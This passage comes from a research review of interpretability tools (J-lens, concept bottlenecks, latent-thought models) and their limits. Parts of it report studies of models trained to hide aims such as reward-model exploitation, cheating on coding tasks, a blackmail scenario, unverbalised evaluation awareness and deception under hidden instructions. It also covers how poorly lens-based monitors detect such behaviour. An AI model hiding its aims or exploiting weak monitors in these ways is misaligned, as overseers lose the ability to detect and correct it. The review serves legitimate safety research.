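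The line-length result makes the reply more plausible for J-lens concepts than for probe results, because it shows that the model can make a concept available when a question requires it. The reply fails for untrained networks, which have no tasks, and for the quotient in the arithmetic networks. The quotient depends on all three inputs, so the D token can contain it only when N and B come earlier in the prompt. In that case only the output positions could read the quotient from the D token, and they don't read it.

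Even where the reply is right, it supports the concept but not the explanation of a particular answer. The word "Spanish" in the J-lens helps explain why the model named García Márquez, but it is much weaker evidence about why the model's next sentence was in Spanish.

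## Reasoning that a list of concepts leaves out

A model may use every concept that a lens finds in its activations and still rely mostly on computation that those concepts don't capture. Gurnee and colleagues roughly estimated how much the J-lens misses with an attribution graph, which maps how parts of a model's activations influence later parts. For the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 in Claude Sonnet 4.5, they split each activation into a few J-lens vectors and a remainder, then traced the influences back from the answer, 49. The graph had named steps for 21, 42 and "doubled", but most of the influence on the answer passed through the unnamed remainders.

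The graph also had gaps between the named steps. The 21 received some input from "seventeen" and from the remainder at the token "17", but none from the 4. The 2 never appeared by name, although "doubled" did. The proportions are approximate, because there are many ways to split an activation into J-lens vectors, and a remainder can contain concepts that the lens represents poorly. Gurnee and colleagues treat such a graph as only a skeleton of the computation.

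### Who does what to whom

Swapping "model" and "user" in the sentence "The model plans to deceive the user" reverses its meaning but leaves its concepts the same. A developer would want an alarm for the original sentence, but a list with "model", "user", "plan" and "deceive" fits both versions. The list lacks role binding, the information about which entity fills which role. In November 2026, Dawlah and colleagues tested whether J-space contains this information in three open models: Qwen3.6-27B, Gemma-3-12B and Gemma-3-27B-IT. Only Gemma-3-27B-IT had been trained to follow instructions.

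They wrote 2,400 sentences in groups of four, where the sentences in each group share the same two people and verb. After each sentence they asked the model a question such as "Who treated someone?" and compared the probabilities of the two answers. The table shows one group. The log-odds are positive when "doctor" is more probable and negative when "lawyer" is.

| Sentence | Doctor's role | Log-odds of "doctor" over "lawyer" |
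| --- | --- | --- |
| The doctor treated the lawyer. | Doer | +8.75 |
| The lawyer was treated by the doctor. | Doer | +8.37 |
| The doctor was treated by the lawyer. | Recipient | −1.00 |
| The lawyer treated the doctor. | Recipient | −2.38 |

The model gets all four right, so it must represent the roles somehow. To find out where, the researchers trained linear probes to tell doers from recipients, using activations from about three quarters of the way through each network. One probe read the full activation. Another read only its J-space part, the best-fitting sum of up to 16 J-lens vectors, and a third read the remainder. As a control, they also trained a probe on the activation's amounts along 16 random directions. At the last token of the sentence, where guessing would score 50%, the accuracies were:

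| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full activation | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| 16 random directions | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

Sixteen directions picked at random contained slightly more information about the roles than the J-space part did. More flexible probes didn't change this. The J-lens did show some grammatical words, such as "Passive" and "pronoun" on Gemma-3-27B-IT, but someone who read "Passive" would still need the sentence to know who treated whom.

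The near-perfect scores in the first row need a caveat, because when the researchers trained the probes on some pairs of people and tested them on another pair, accuracy at the last token fell well below 50% for every version of the activation. They attribute this to how they set up the probes. At the token for the person, probes on the full activation did work on new pairs, but with only 59% to 64% accuracy, compared with 51% to 52% for the J-space part. The evidence that J-space lacks the roles is therefore stronger than the evidence that the rest of the activation holds them in a general form.

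#### Steering and ablating the roles

Dawlah and colleagues also looked for a direction that makes the model more likely to name a given person as the doer, and pushed activations along it. If the push only makes "doctor" a more likely answer overall, the log-odds rise by the same amount whether the doctor treated the lawyer or the lawyer treated the doctor. For example, adding 1 to both +8.75 and −2.38 leaves the gap between them at 11.13. If the push changes which person the model has bound to the role, the gap should shrink, because the model then represents the two sentences more similarly.

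On Gemma-3-12B, pushing towards the doer raised the log-odds by 0.94, pushing the other way lowered them by 0.99, and pushing in a random direction had almost no effect. But the gap changed no more than when the researchers pushed along the direction for a person who wasn't in the sentence. On Gemma-3-27B-IT, stronger pushes changed the gap more, but so did equally strong pushes for the absent person. On Qwen, the pushes didn't reliably change even the answer.

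This result is weak evidence about whether J-space directions take part in role binding. Dawlah and colleagues derived the direction from the gradient of the answer, much like a J-lens vector, so it may represent the answer "doctor" and be unrelated to roles. The edits may also have been too weak. As a check, they swapped the J-lens coordinates of one person for those of another, such as "doctor" for "nurse", and the probability of the new person changed by less than half a percentage point in all three models. They edited one layer at one token, whereas the successful swaps in Claude covered every token and a band of layers. They acknowledge that the failed check leaves the steering result inconclusive.

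The ablation gave a clearer result in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. The researchers removed the ten most active J-lens vectors at a single layer and asked about the roles again. They also asked, as a comparison, which of the two people fitted a professional description, which requires remembering the people but not their roles. Removing the vectors at the person's token lowered accuracy on roles from 99.0% to 74.0%, while accuracy on the comparison question stayed at 92.0%. Removing ten random directions barely lowered accuracy. Accuracy on roles also fell when the researchers used the R-lens or a second version of the J-lens.

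In Qwen, the same edit only lowered accuracy on roles from 79.0% to 76.8%, even though it changed the activation about five times as much as the random edit. In Gemma-3-12B, accuracy fell from 88.3% to 73.6%, but the model also got worse at the comparison question. Editing the last token of the sentence made almost no difference in any of the models.

Dawlah and colleagues argue that the damage in Gemma-3-27B-IT proves that their test works, so the other two models don't use J-space for roles. That conclusion is fair for Qwen, but in Gemma-3-12B the drop was also large, and the comparison failed to isolate its cause. It is also unclear why removing J-lens vectors should damage role binding if those vectors contain so little about roles. The model might need the concept "doctor" at that token to attach a role to it, but store the role somewhere else.

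Tools that produce phrases could show relations between concepts that a list of words leaves out. On the emails from the blackmail test, Gurnee and colleagues' oracle lens gave "blackmail him by revealing" and "expose his affair and", which at least indicate who would do what to whom. But a phrase like this could come from the obvious reading of the emails. Dawlah and colleagues' test would be better for checking this, because its sentences make both assignments of the roles equally plausible, and they suggest repeating it with natural language autoencoders.

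### Steps with nothing readable in them

A list of concepts omits the relations between them even when all the right concepts are present. In other cases, it contains no word for information that the model uses. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 broke lines at the right column, the J-lens showed no numbers, although they appeared when the researchers asked for the count. Gurnee and colleagues repeated this on eleven passages. Numbers were almost absent when the model only had to continue the text, more common when it had to give the count, and most common when it had to give the first letter of the count, although that answer contains no number. The model did each task correctly nearly every time. It seems to make the count readable when a further operation requires it, and otherwise to keep it in some form that the lens can't read.

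The same thing happens with grammar. The researchers gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model answered "unacceptable", and "adjective" did not appear in the readings of the passage. When they asked what part of speech the next word would be, "adjective" appeared at three positions in the same passage. They found this pattern for verb tense, British spelling and several other properties. The model's answers fit the property in every case, so it was using the information whichever question they asked.

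A J-lens reading can follow an instruction while the model's representation of the text hardly changes. In one test, the prompt contained JavaScript code and told the model to imagine that it was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the J-lens, but the output of a probe that distinguished real Python from other code, and ignored the J-space part of the activation, hardly moved. Someone who saw "python" in the reading could not tell whether the model was reading Python or only imagining it. The reverse happened with verb tense. A sentence in the past tense moved the output of a tense probe by six standard deviations, while "past" stayed far down the J-lens ranking.

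#### Removing the readable concepts from fourteen tasks

To see how much a model can do without readable concepts, Gurnee and colleagues tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks while removing the ten most active J-lens vectors at every token, again keeping the vectors for its likely next words. They ran the ablation at three strengths, which differed in how many layers it covered. At the strongest setting, accuracy on two-hop questions fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero.

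| Effect on Sonnet 4.5 | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Almost none, even at the heaviest strength | Multiple-choice exam questions, finding the odd one out, extracting an answer from a passage, classifying sentiment, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English |
| Score falls well below that of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 | Two-hop questions, trivia questions, analogies, decoding a Caesar cipher, translation, summaries, sonnets |
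| Depends on how the model answers | School mathematics problems, which hold up much better with written working than with an immediate answer |

The ablation changed the model's predictions much less on ordinary text than on two-hop questions. The predictions that did change usually depended on something the model had to infer from the context, such as the subject of a clinical paper or the nationality of the botanist a species was named after. The ablated model still wrote fluently, but its continuations became generic.

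Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model can parse, classify and extract text without these concepts, but can't form an abstract picture of the context and use it to produce something new. The results also fit a simpler division by type of answer. In the tasks it can still do, the model picks from a few options or copies from a passage, and in the others it has to come up with the answer itself. Exam questions and trivia questions both depend on remembered facts, but only the trivia scores collapsed, perhaps because an ablated model may still recognise a right answer that it can no longer produce.

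The tasks that survived the ablation may also depend on readable concepts it left in place, since it removed ten J-lens vectors and around 25 are typically active at once. But the model did these tasks about as well without the strongest concepts in its readings, so those concepts can't explain much of how it does them. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no way to predict whether the model will need J-space for a new task.

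Writing out the working protects arithmetic from the ablation because it puts the intermediate results in the text. To answer (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 at once, the model has to hold 21 in its activations until a later layer doubles it. If it writes "21" first, attention can fetch the number from the text whenever the model needs it. The design of the experiment probably adds to the difference, because the ablation doesn't remove likely next words. Those include 21 just before the model writes it, but never when the model has to answer immediately.

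#### How much of a change in behaviour is readable

Another experiment gives a rough measure of how much readable concepts contribute to a model's conduct. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write a principled reflection whenever someone interrupted a task to ask for one. In the tests nobody interrupted, but the model still behaved more honestly than before. The researchers then removed J-lens vectors for words to do with ethics and reflection. Scores run from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (actively deceptive):

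| Test | Before training | After training | Before training, vectors removed | After training, vectors removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting on a task in which the agent had faked a software bug | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Answering users under a hidden instruction to deceive them | 0.38 | 0.05 | 0.48 | 0.23 |

In the first test, removing the vectors undid nearly all of the improvement. In the second, the trained model remained much more honest than the untrained one, and the gap shrank only from 0.33 to 0.25. The researchers chose the words by hand, so they may have missed some that mattered. If they didn't, the J-lens would not have shown most of what the training changed in the second test.

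### Ideas without a one-word name

In the graph for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, multiplying by 2 appears as "doubled", but adding 7 has no label. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the model may also treat "add 7" as a single operation, and that the lens can't show it because English has no single word for it. If so, adding 7 is as real a step in the model as doubling, even though the graph doesn't name it.

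Many ordinary concepts have the same problem. "Prompt injection", an attack that hides instructions in text a model reads, appears in the lens as "prompt" and "injection", and the reader has to connect the two. On 126 questions whose unstated step had a name of one to four tokens, the J-lens found one-token names well but did much worse as the names got longer. Averaging the scores of a name's tokens didn't help. The template lens found long names about as often as short ones, but it uses a word list, and an abstract idea may not have an agreed name to put on that list.

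Several words in a reading can also stand for one idea. When the model had read only the word "shark" in a list, the J-lens already showed "whale", "submarine" and "ocean". With a list of 80 words from one category, nearly the whole category appeared within the first few items, including words the model hadn't reached yet. "Whale" in such a reading is therefore weak evidence that the model's reasoning involves whales. When the listed words were unrelated, only about six of those already read appeared at any point, and only one or two at any single layer. Attention can still retrieve the others from earlier positions, so a reading at one position is a poor record of what the model has available.

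A reading can be meaningful even when it makes no sense to the researchers. One sparse-autoencoder feature in Claude was most active on passages about neutron capture, a conference on graph algorithms and the measurement of the Hubble constant, so the natural label would be "technical writing". But its J-lens words were "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the passages turned out to include hoaxes and April Fools' papers. When the feature was suppressed in the blackmail test, the number of runs in which the model remarked that it was being tested fell from 28 to 10 out of 50. An auditor who saw "fraud" over a paragraph on neutron capture, without knowing about the hoaxes, might well have ignored it.

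### Checking a model by its readouts

A monitor is used to determine from a reading whether something is happening in a particular conversation. To measure its accuracy, researchers need cases where they know the answer independently of the reading.

A reader of the J-lens paper ran such a test on Qwen2.5-7B and posted the results online. The model answered multiple-choice questions that were hard for it to check, such as adding up digits, and each question included a hint pointing to a wrong option. The reader built a detector to distinguish cases where the model followed the hint from cases where it worked out the right answer. Every question contained a hint, and the reader discarded all answers whose written reasoning mentioned it, so the detector could not rely on either clue. It added up J-lens scores for a set of words chosen using two phrasings of the hint, and the reader tested it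 on 282 examples with three other phrasings.

The J-lens did no better than a program that counted words in the transcript. Evidently the two kinds of answer differed in wording even when the model never mentioned the hint, and a simple text monitor could detect the difference. The reader still thought the lens looked useful for generating hypotheses. The test covered one small model, one behaviour and one layer, so the result doesn't carry over directly to Claude. But it shows that a monitor of hidden activity has to do better than one that reads only the text.

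#### Detecting unspoken awareness of a test

A model's awareness that it is being tested is harder to label, because asking about it changes the situation. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the sign § in its answers whenever it believes it is being evaluated. They fine-tuned it on about 164,000 invented documents describing a family of models that do this. Further training stopped the model from discussing evaluations or the sign in its written reasoning. The sign in the final answer served as the label.

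The label seems to track something real. When the model was told in the system prompt that the conversation was not an evaluation, it used the sign in fewer than 1% of answers on every set of prompts. When told that it was, the model used the sign much more often on most sets. But the model mainly recognised exam-like questions. Without being told either way, it used the sign on 99.7% of questions from the MMLU exam benchmark and 5.0% of the harmful requests in HarmBench. The sign was more common where the original model had remarked on test questions, and slightly less common where it had remarked on the intent behind a request.

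Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations recorded before it appeared, using tools built on the original model, which attaches no such meaning to the sign. They report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen case with the sign scores higher than one without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. All the methods worked best just before the model began its reasoning:

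| Prompts | Best J-lens readout | Best probe | Activation oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WildChat (conversations with real users) | 0.821 | 0.794 | 0.562 |
| BBH (reasoning problems) | 0.777 | 0.850 | 0.716 |
| EvalAwareBench (built to study evaluation awareness) | 0.657 | 0.512 | 0.702 |
| Triggers (also about evaluation awareness) | 0.516 | 0.527 | 0.517 |
| Median | 0.717 | 0.661 | 0.632 |

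The J-lens did best overall, but the table overstates its performance because it shows only the best of 22 ways of scoring J-lens readings, chosen on these same prompts. A version similar to Anthropic's own measure reached a median of only 0.531. The BBH scores mean very little, because whether a prompt began with "Answer" or "Make" predicted the sign with an AUC of 0.973, better than any method in the table.

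The test may also be unfair to the tools in some ways. The model might recognise an evaluation only after it starts reasoning, so there would be nothing to find beforehand. That probably isn't the main problem, since the probes mostly did no better later in the reasoning. Fine-tuning could also have shifted the model's activations away from those the tools were built on. Donnelly and colleagues point out that their setting is easy in other ways, because the model relies on obvious cues and states its conclusion. They judge that none of the methods is reliable yet.

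Gurnee and colleagues had reported a much better figure, an AUC of 0.853 on audit transcripts of Claude Opus 4.6. Their score measures how strongly the J-lens shows "fictional" and "simulation" compared with a hundred unrelated words. But the labels came from a natural language autoencoder, which had flagged positions where the model seemed to be silently aware of a test. The figure therefore measures how well two readouts of the same activations agree, and both could be wrong in the same places.

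Rare events make the problem worse. The autoencoder had flagged only 198 of about 94,000 positions. If a detector caught 80% of these and wrongly flagged 25% of the rest, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.853 allows, it would raise 158 correct alarms and more than 23,000 false ones.

The same score is more useful for comparing whole sets of prompts, where errors on individual cases average out. When the researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the score fell on all eleven sets, and the drop was statistically significant on eight. A developer could use these comparisons to find which tests look artificial to a model, without relying on the score for any one conversation.

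#### Looking for hidden aims

The J-lens has also identified models with aims that researchers had trained into them. One model had learned to exploit supposed biases in the reward models that score its answers, and to hide this from users. "Reward" or "bias" appeared among its top 25 J-lens words on all kinds of prompts, including "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word ever appeared on the J-lens list for a comparison model without the hidden aim, and the logit lens showed neither word in the model with the aim.

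Gurnee and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, its readings contained "fake", "secretly" and "trick". But these words were already common after the model was trained on documents about cheating, before reinforcement learning taught it to cheat. They may reflect the content of those documents as much as any intention. Both tests also relied on comparing the model with a clean version of it, which an auditor may not have.

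Alarming words can appear in a model's readings even when it goes on to behave well. Just before Sonnet 4.5 responded to the blackmail emails, its readings included "leverage", "threatening" and "murder", yet without any intervention it never attempted blackmail. In the online discussion, another reader compared this to a law-abiding police officer who constantly notices opportunities for crime. To distinguish considering blackmail from planning it, a monitor would need to know how the concepts are related, which a list of words leaves out.

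This limit also affected an automated auditor. Gurnee and colleagues gave an AI agent J-lens readings of six transcripts and had it judge 18 claims about what the model had been thinking. On four of the transcripts, it did about as well as an agent using a natural language autoencoder, the tool that had supplied the correct answers. On a transcript where the model was paid for even numbers and gave 42 to a user who had asked for an odd one, the J-lens agent scored 4.5 out of 10 and the autoencoder agent scored 10. The J-lens agent couldn't establish, for example, whether the model registered that its answer had achieved a hidden goal from the words the lens showed, which were "reward", "contestant" and "rejection".

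Gurnee and colleagues, who developed the J-lens, suggest running it over large numbers of transcripts to flag some for closer review, because each reading takes little compute, but they do not think it is enough by itself to monitor a model's alignment. In the December 2026 update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team, Lindsey takes a similar view of tools that translate activations into text. Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on these tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard. The team has also found it hard to explain a model's mechanisms completely, and now gives priority to safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months.

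## Networks designed with an explicit intermediate step

The networks discussed so far were not designed to contain readable concepts, but researchers can build the intermediate step into a network so that they know in advance where to look for it. Concept bottleneck models first compute named concepts, then predict the answer from those concepts alone. Continuous-thought models run several rounds of hidden computation before answering, instead of writing out their reasoning.

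### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split a network into two stages:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

The first stage, g, takes an input x and scores each concept on a fixed list. The second stage, f, computes the answer ŷ from these scores alone. One such network identifies birds in photographs by scoring 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and using the scores to choose among 200 species. Another grades arthritis in knee x-rays using ten clinical concepts, such as bone spurs.

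A network like this for the spider prompt would score "spider", "ant" and other animals, then calculate the number of legs from those scores. The answer would have to depend on the animal scores, because f would have no other input. A user can also correct a wrong score and see how the answer changes. On the x-rays, where grades run from 0 to 3, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3.

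Koh and colleagues trained the two stages in three ways:

| Training | How the stages learn | Wrong species |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | f learns from the true concepts, not from g's scores | 24.0% |
| Sequential | g learns the concepts, then f learns from g's scores | 24.3% |
| Joint | g and f learn together, and g also adjusts its scores to improve the answer | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, for comparison | No concepts | 17.5% |

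Joint training makes the bottleneck almost as accurate as an ordinary network. But it also lets g change what the scores mean.

### How a score can contain the answer

A score is usually a number between 0 and 1 or on a wider scale, not a plain yes or no. In a made-up example, a network has to tell species A from species B using a single concept, "red wing". Half the birds of each species have red wings, so wing colour gives no information about the species. Suppose g produces these scores:

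| Wing | Species | "Red wing" score | Rounded score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | A | 0.9 | 1 |
| Red | B | 0.7 | 1 |
| Not red | A | 0.3 | 0 |
| Not red | B | 0.1 | 0 |

The rounded score is correct for every bird. But f can also identify every bird's species, by answering A when the score is above 0.8 or between 0.2 and 0.5, and B otherwise. If a user replaces each score with the true value, 1 or 0, f answers A for every bird with red wings and B for all the others, and its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%. The answer depends on the "red wing" score, but f relies on differences in the score that don't indicate whether the wings are red.

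Researchers call this leakage. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues found it in the x-ray task by training models with only one concept each. When f used the concept's true value, the typical error was between 0.59 and 0.80, depending on the concept. When f used the score from a jointly trained model, the error was between 0.44 and 0.50, close to the 0.42 for a joint model with all ten concepts. A single score evidently contained much more information about the arthritis grade than the concept's true value did.

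Separate training brought the errors much closer to those from the true concepts, though the sequential models' errors were still slightly lower for nine of the ten concepts. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only safe choice.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) show in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* that sequential training can leak a lot of information. Their network had to decide whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from two scores, "is 4" and "is 5". They removed all the 4s and 5s from the data, so the true value of both concepts was always "no", which didn't help with the task. Although g had learned its scores without any information about the task, f used them to reach 69% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

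This works because a score reflects how far an image lies from the network's boundary for a concept such as "is 4". Two such distances roughly locate the image among the others, and odd and even digits tend to lie in different places. No part of the network has to be trained to hide the answer in the scores.

An incomplete list of concepts makes leakage worse. In another experiment, the network had to predict whether at least two of three numbers were positive, but it had concepts for only two of the numbers. The true values of these two concepts allow an AUC of at most 0.875, but the jointly trained model reached 0.999. Each of its two scores also partly predicted whether the third number was positive. Mahinpei and colleagues added an unlabelled score for the missing concept, but the named scores still contained information about other concepts.

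### Measuring leakage

High concept accuracy doesn't rule out leakage, as the red-wing example shows. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, compared two models that both predicted the concepts and the answers perfectly on images of simple shapes. When they replaced the predicted concept scores with the true concepts, one model did as well as an f trained on the true concepts from the start, but the other's accuracy was 67 percentage points lower.

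They propose a measure called concepts-task leakage (CTL). For concept i it is

CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer y, and I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. CTL is how much more information the score ĉ_i gives about the answer than the true concept c_i does, as a share of the total uncertainty. In the red-wing example, the true concept gives 0 bits about the species and the score gives 1 bit. The total uncertainty is also 1 bit, so CTL is 1, the maximum.

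Across eight datasets, models with higher CTL tended to lose more accuracy when they received the true concepts, with correlations from 0.49 to 0.84. However, CTL measures each score separately, so it would miss information about the answer that exists only in the combination of two scores.

A low CTL can also be misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports an average CTL of 0.052 for a standard concept bottleneck model and about 0.1 for two newer designs. A fourth design had a CTL of only 0.002, meaning its concept scores contain almost no extra information about the answer, but this is because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts.

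### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy for leakage is to round each score to 0 or 1 before passing it to f. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on artificial data where the concept was unrelated to the answer. Accuracy was high with the original scores and fell to about 50% after rounding, as expected. Parisini and colleagues consider leakage impossible by definition in models that combine rounding with independent training, and their leakage measure was close to zero for such models.

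Mahinpei and colleagues are less optimistic because many yes-or-no concepts can together contain a lot of information. They found that a modest number of random, meaningless concepts captured more about the digit images than one might expect, even after rounding. The bird network's 112 attributes allow far more combinations than it needs to tell 200 species apart.

*Concept Flow Models* (2026) gives a related result for unrounded scores. If a linear classifier can separate the classes using d numbers per image, it can very probably still separate them using random concepts, as long as the number of concepts is at least on the order of d. High accuracy with a long list of concepts is therefore weak evidence that the concepts' names matter.

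Rounding also tends to reduce accuracy. Some designs compensate by adding a side channel that lets f use other information from the image. According to *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024), this improves accuracy but makes the model harder to interpret and correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) counts the side channel itself as a form of leakage, which seems right because the answer no longer depends only on the named concepts.

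Another option is to penalise extra information during training. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports that this consistently reduced leakage on three image datasets. But the improvement is hard to interpret because the paper relies on two older measures that Parisini and colleagues found to be well above zero even for models with rounded scores and independent training.

Some researchers accept leakage and try to ensure that correcting a concept still helps. Espinosa Zarlenga argued in 2026 that leakage is harmless under two conditions: the model must keep all the relevant information that the concepts leave out, and each concept's own information must stay in its own score. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, prove that a correction can still increase the error by any amount when the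 model meets the second condition exactly and comes arbitrarily close to meeting the first. This can happen because f has learned to interpret each score together with the extra information, so correcting the score alone can produce a combination that f handles badly.

Verghese and colleagues also point out that users will normally correct only a few concepts, so they add a training penalty whenever correcting one more concept increases the error. Combined with an earlier penalty that covers only the case where every concept is correct, the new penalty made harmful corrections much rarer and less severe. This makes the model easier to supervise, but the concept scores can still contain information that the concepts' names don't describe.

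#### What happens before the bottleneck

Even without leakage, a bottleneck doesn't show how the network arrived at its scores. The attribute labels for the bird photographs were noisy, so Koh and colleagues gave all birds of a species the same attributes by majority vote. A network could therefore recognise the species first and then score the attributes that go with it, and f would turn those scores back into the species. Every score would be accurate and f would use them all, but the network would have identified the bird before scoring any attributes.

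Margeloiu and colleagues tested the concept "wing pattern" with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a score. The maps covered the whole bird instead of the wing, in both independently and jointly trained models. The researchers caution that saliency methods may not be suited to this task.

### Continuous-thought models

A language model that writes out its reasoning turns its final activation into a word at each step, and then takes that word back in as input. Continuous-thought models skip the word and use the vector itself as the next input. Aswal and colleagues describe the loop with two equations, written here in slightly simpler notation:

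h_t = F(x, e_1, …, e_t)

e_t+1 = u(h_t)

Here x is the question, F is the transformer, and h_t is the last-layer activation at the latest position, called a "latent thought". The function u turns this activation into the next input. After a fixed number of rounds, often six, the model writes its answer as usual.

The best-known examples are Coconut and CODI. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (2026) explains that Coconut passes the activation on unchanged, while CODI first puts it through a small trained network. Both learn from examples of written reasoning. Coconut's training replaces all the written steps with vectors, in stages. CODI learns to solve problems both with written steps and with vectors, and its training makes the activations just before the answer similar in the two cases.

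This loop is not a bottleneck. Attention still connects the answer to the question, so the model can answer without using its thoughts.

#### Swapping thoughts between problems

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, trained a small CODI model with three layers on a task with a known intermediate value. The model receives three numbers and has to compute

s_2 = x_1 × x_2 + 1

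s_3 = s_2 × x_3 + 1

keeping only the remainder after division by 50 each time. For the numbers 3, 4 and 5, the intermediate value s_2 is 13. The answer s_3 is 16, because 13 × 5 + 1 = 66. Linear probes could read s_2 almost perfectly from all six thoughts.

To test whether the model used the intermediate value, Liang and Pan paired problems that had the same third number but different intermediate values. In one pair, the first problem's answer is 16, while the second problem uses the numbers 3, 6 and 5, which give an intermediate value of 19 and an answer of 46. The researchers patched the activation at a single position from the second problem, the donor, into a run on the first. If the model uses the intermediate value at that position, its answer should change from 16 to 46.

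In a separate test, they let the answer position attend to the question and to only one position at a time among the thoughts and the markers around them.

| Position | Swap gives the donor's answer | Accuracy when the answer can use only this position |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marker before the thoughts | 90.1% | 4.9% |
| Thought 1 | 80.1% | 87% |
| Thought 2 | 71.5% | 97% |
| Thought 5 | 0.5% | 47% |
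| Thought 6 | about 0% | 28% |

The early swaps are good evidence that s_2 is a real step, because the model can produce the donor's answer only by combining the new value with the third number. The marker has the largest effect in the swap test but is almost useless as the only source for the answer, so its influence must pass through the thoughts that follow it.

The fifth thought shows the opposite pattern. Swapping it almost never produces the donor's answer, but the model can solve nearly half the problems when the fifth thought is the only one available. It seems to contain a usable copy of s_2 that has little influence while the earlier copies are intact. The loop probably explains part of the contrast, since a swap also changes the later thoughts but not the earlier ones.

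When Liang and Pan gave the model a wrong third number, copying thoughts from a correct run never restored the right answer, but copying the activation at the answer position did. The model therefore combines s_2 with the third number only at the end.

#### Longer calculations

The step-by-step pattern mostly disappears when the calculation gets longer. With three multiplications, both intermediate values usually appeared in the model's activations. With four or more, Liang and Pan could reliably read only the last one or two values. Giving the model up to 20 thoughts did not reliably make the earlier values readable.

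They attribute this to the arithmetic. For example, 13 × 10 and 18 × 10 both leave a remainder of 30 after division by 50, so the difference between 13 and 18 no longer matters. More than half of the possible multipliers merge values in this way, so the early steps of a long calculation have less effect on the result. Multiplication never merges values when the task uses remainders after division by 41, a prime number. With this change, the model's accuracy dropped sharply, and on long calculations not even the last intermediate value was readable. Training the model on step-by-step solutions and giving it space for the steps were not enough to make it carry out every step.

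### Whether readable patterns explain performance

Earlier researchers had cited two patterns as evidence that latent thoughts are reasoning steps. On puzzles that require following links through a graph, Coconut's thoughts seem to represent several possible nodes, with gradually increasing weight on those that lead to the target, which resembles a search. On school mathematics problems, researchers using the logit lens found intermediate results in CODI's thoughts, as if the model were using a scratchpad.

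Aswal and colleagues trained versions of GPT-2 to test whether these patterns come from the loop. Their control model went through the same training stages as Coconut but received fixed learned vectors instead of its own activations. It showed the same search pattern as Coconut. On the mathematics problems, the control model's activations contained correct intermediate results more often than CODI's, although the control model solved far fewer problems.

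The control can still compute something at the extra positions, and the patterns could reflect that computation. But they aren't evidence that the loop produces step-by-step reasoning, and finding more intermediate results doesn't mean a model reasons better.

The researchers also removed the thoughts when testing the models:

| Model | Graph puzzles | Without thoughts | Mathematics | Without thoughts |
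| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without the loop | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's search pattern appears on the graph puzzles, where it performs just as well without its thoughts. It does need them for mathematics, but in every model, the intermediate results in the thoughts match the order of the written steps less closely as the reasoning goes on.

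Aswal and colleagues greatly amplified the directions in Coconut's thoughts to which its prediction error was most sensitive. This changed its answers to the graph puzzles much more often than amplifying random directions did. They conclude that the thoughts' influence is a matter of degree. However, some of these edits multiplied part of a thought by as much as 100, so they provide little evidence of how much the thoughts matter in normal use.

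### Where the studies disagree

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more favourable in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, describing latent thoughts as faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps and early thoughts as especially important. Part of their evidence is that a linear map can use the thoughts to predict a model's activations at the end of each corresponding written step. This shows that the thoughts contain related information, but the thoughts and activations both depend on the same problem, so one could predict the other even if the thoughts were not reasoning steps.

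Their own interventions had fairly small effects. Removing all the thoughts changed 10.7% of answers, and removing all but the first changed 8.7%. Transplanting the thoughts from one problem into another changed only 2.5% of answers, compared with 95.0% for transplanted written reasoning. They emphasise that the transplanted thoughts moved the model towards the donor problem's answer in 48.3% of cases, against 30.0% for written reasoning. But a random change would do so about half the time if it were equally likely to move the model either way.

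Editing an early thought in a direction chosen to favour a particular answer changed more of the answers, between 21% and 24%. This shows that the thoughts can influence the model's answers, but not that the model normally uses them as reasoning steps.

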